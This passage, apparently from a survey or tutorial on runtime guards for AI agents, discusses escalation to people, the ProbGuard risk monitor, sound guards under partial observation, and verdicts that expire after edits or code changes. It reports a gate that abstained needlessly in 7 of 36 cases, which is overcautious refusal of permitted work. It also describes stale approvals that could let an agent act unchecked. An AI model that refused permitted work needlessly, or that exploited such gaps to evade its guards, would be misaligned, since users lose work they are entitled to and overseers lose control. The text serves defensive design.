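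Asking a person is the most flexible of these, but it can use up the time the agent was supposed to save. In Shan and colleagues' experiment, the gate that recorded conflicts abstained in 19 of 36 cases, 7 of them needlessly. A monitor that estimates risk could reduce the person's workload. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which learns from earlier runs how likely a violation is and warns before it happens. In tests with household agents, it cut unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent while the agents still completed 80 per cent of their tasks. Dantas and colleagues propose warnings for likely violations and blocking for certain and serious ones, but none of the studies in their survey compares the two on the same tasks.

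A fallback is safe only with respect to particular rules. In the medical-evacuation example, refusing to launch complies with the rule on medical markings but can break the rule that urgent casualties must leave within an hour. If the refund agent closes every doubtful case, P1 holds, but no customer with a doubtful case gets paid. Sending the case to a reviewer is usually better, because the code then takes over and the reviewer can still pay.

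Gathering a fact is often the least disruptive option, especially if the code only has to read a database. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) works out when this can succeed. Given a set of possible worlds and what the system can observe in each, a sound guard may accept an action only if it is acceptable in every world that matches the observations. Such a guard can accept every acceptable action only if no two worlds that look the same require opposite decisions. If damaged and undamaged parcels have identical entries in the shop's database, another query will not help, and somebody has to open the parcel. The paper also proves that deciding whether a given number of information sources is enough is NP-complete.

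### When a verdict expires

A fact the code has gathered can go out of date before the agent acts on it. In Alglave and Cousot's main example, an agent helps Oma renew her passport. It checks her draft application and records that the draft is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The message "passed" is still in the agent's context and still true of the old draft, but it no longer justifies submitting the new one. The agent has to check the edited draft and also needs authority to submit it.

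Alglave and Cousot therefore record each event's evidence, authority, source and time. Before an action, the guard checks the full record of events instead of the text in the model's context, because a summary of the conversation may have dropped the edit.

The same reasoning applies when the shop changes the agent itself. What ends a verdict depends on what the verdict relied on:

| Verdict | What ends it |
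|---|---|
| True or false whatever the model does, such as P4 and P5 | A change to the code, the model's tools or the rule |
| P1 false because of a payment in the log | A change to the model, its prompt or the code |
| An upper limit on a risk, from test runs | Any of these, or a change in the kind of cases that arrive |
| A run's verdict that holds for any continuation | Nothing, for that run and that rule |
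| A run's verdict that relies on the graph | A change to the code before the case is closed |
| An authorization from the completion-aware gate | A change to the policy or to a field the gate treated as known |

P2's "true" at $h$, for example, relies on the graph. The monitor returns it because fixed code leads from approval to closure. If the shop installs new code while the case is waiting for payment, that reason may no longer hold.

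The shop can automate much of this by storing each verdict with the versions of the model, prompt, code and rule it depends on, and discarding the verdict when any of them changes. Version numbers are not enough for facts that can change within seconds. To catch a change like the earlier one from €40 to €400, the approval has to include the amount. The code then has to compare that amount with the payment just before sending it, and prevent further changes until the money has gone.
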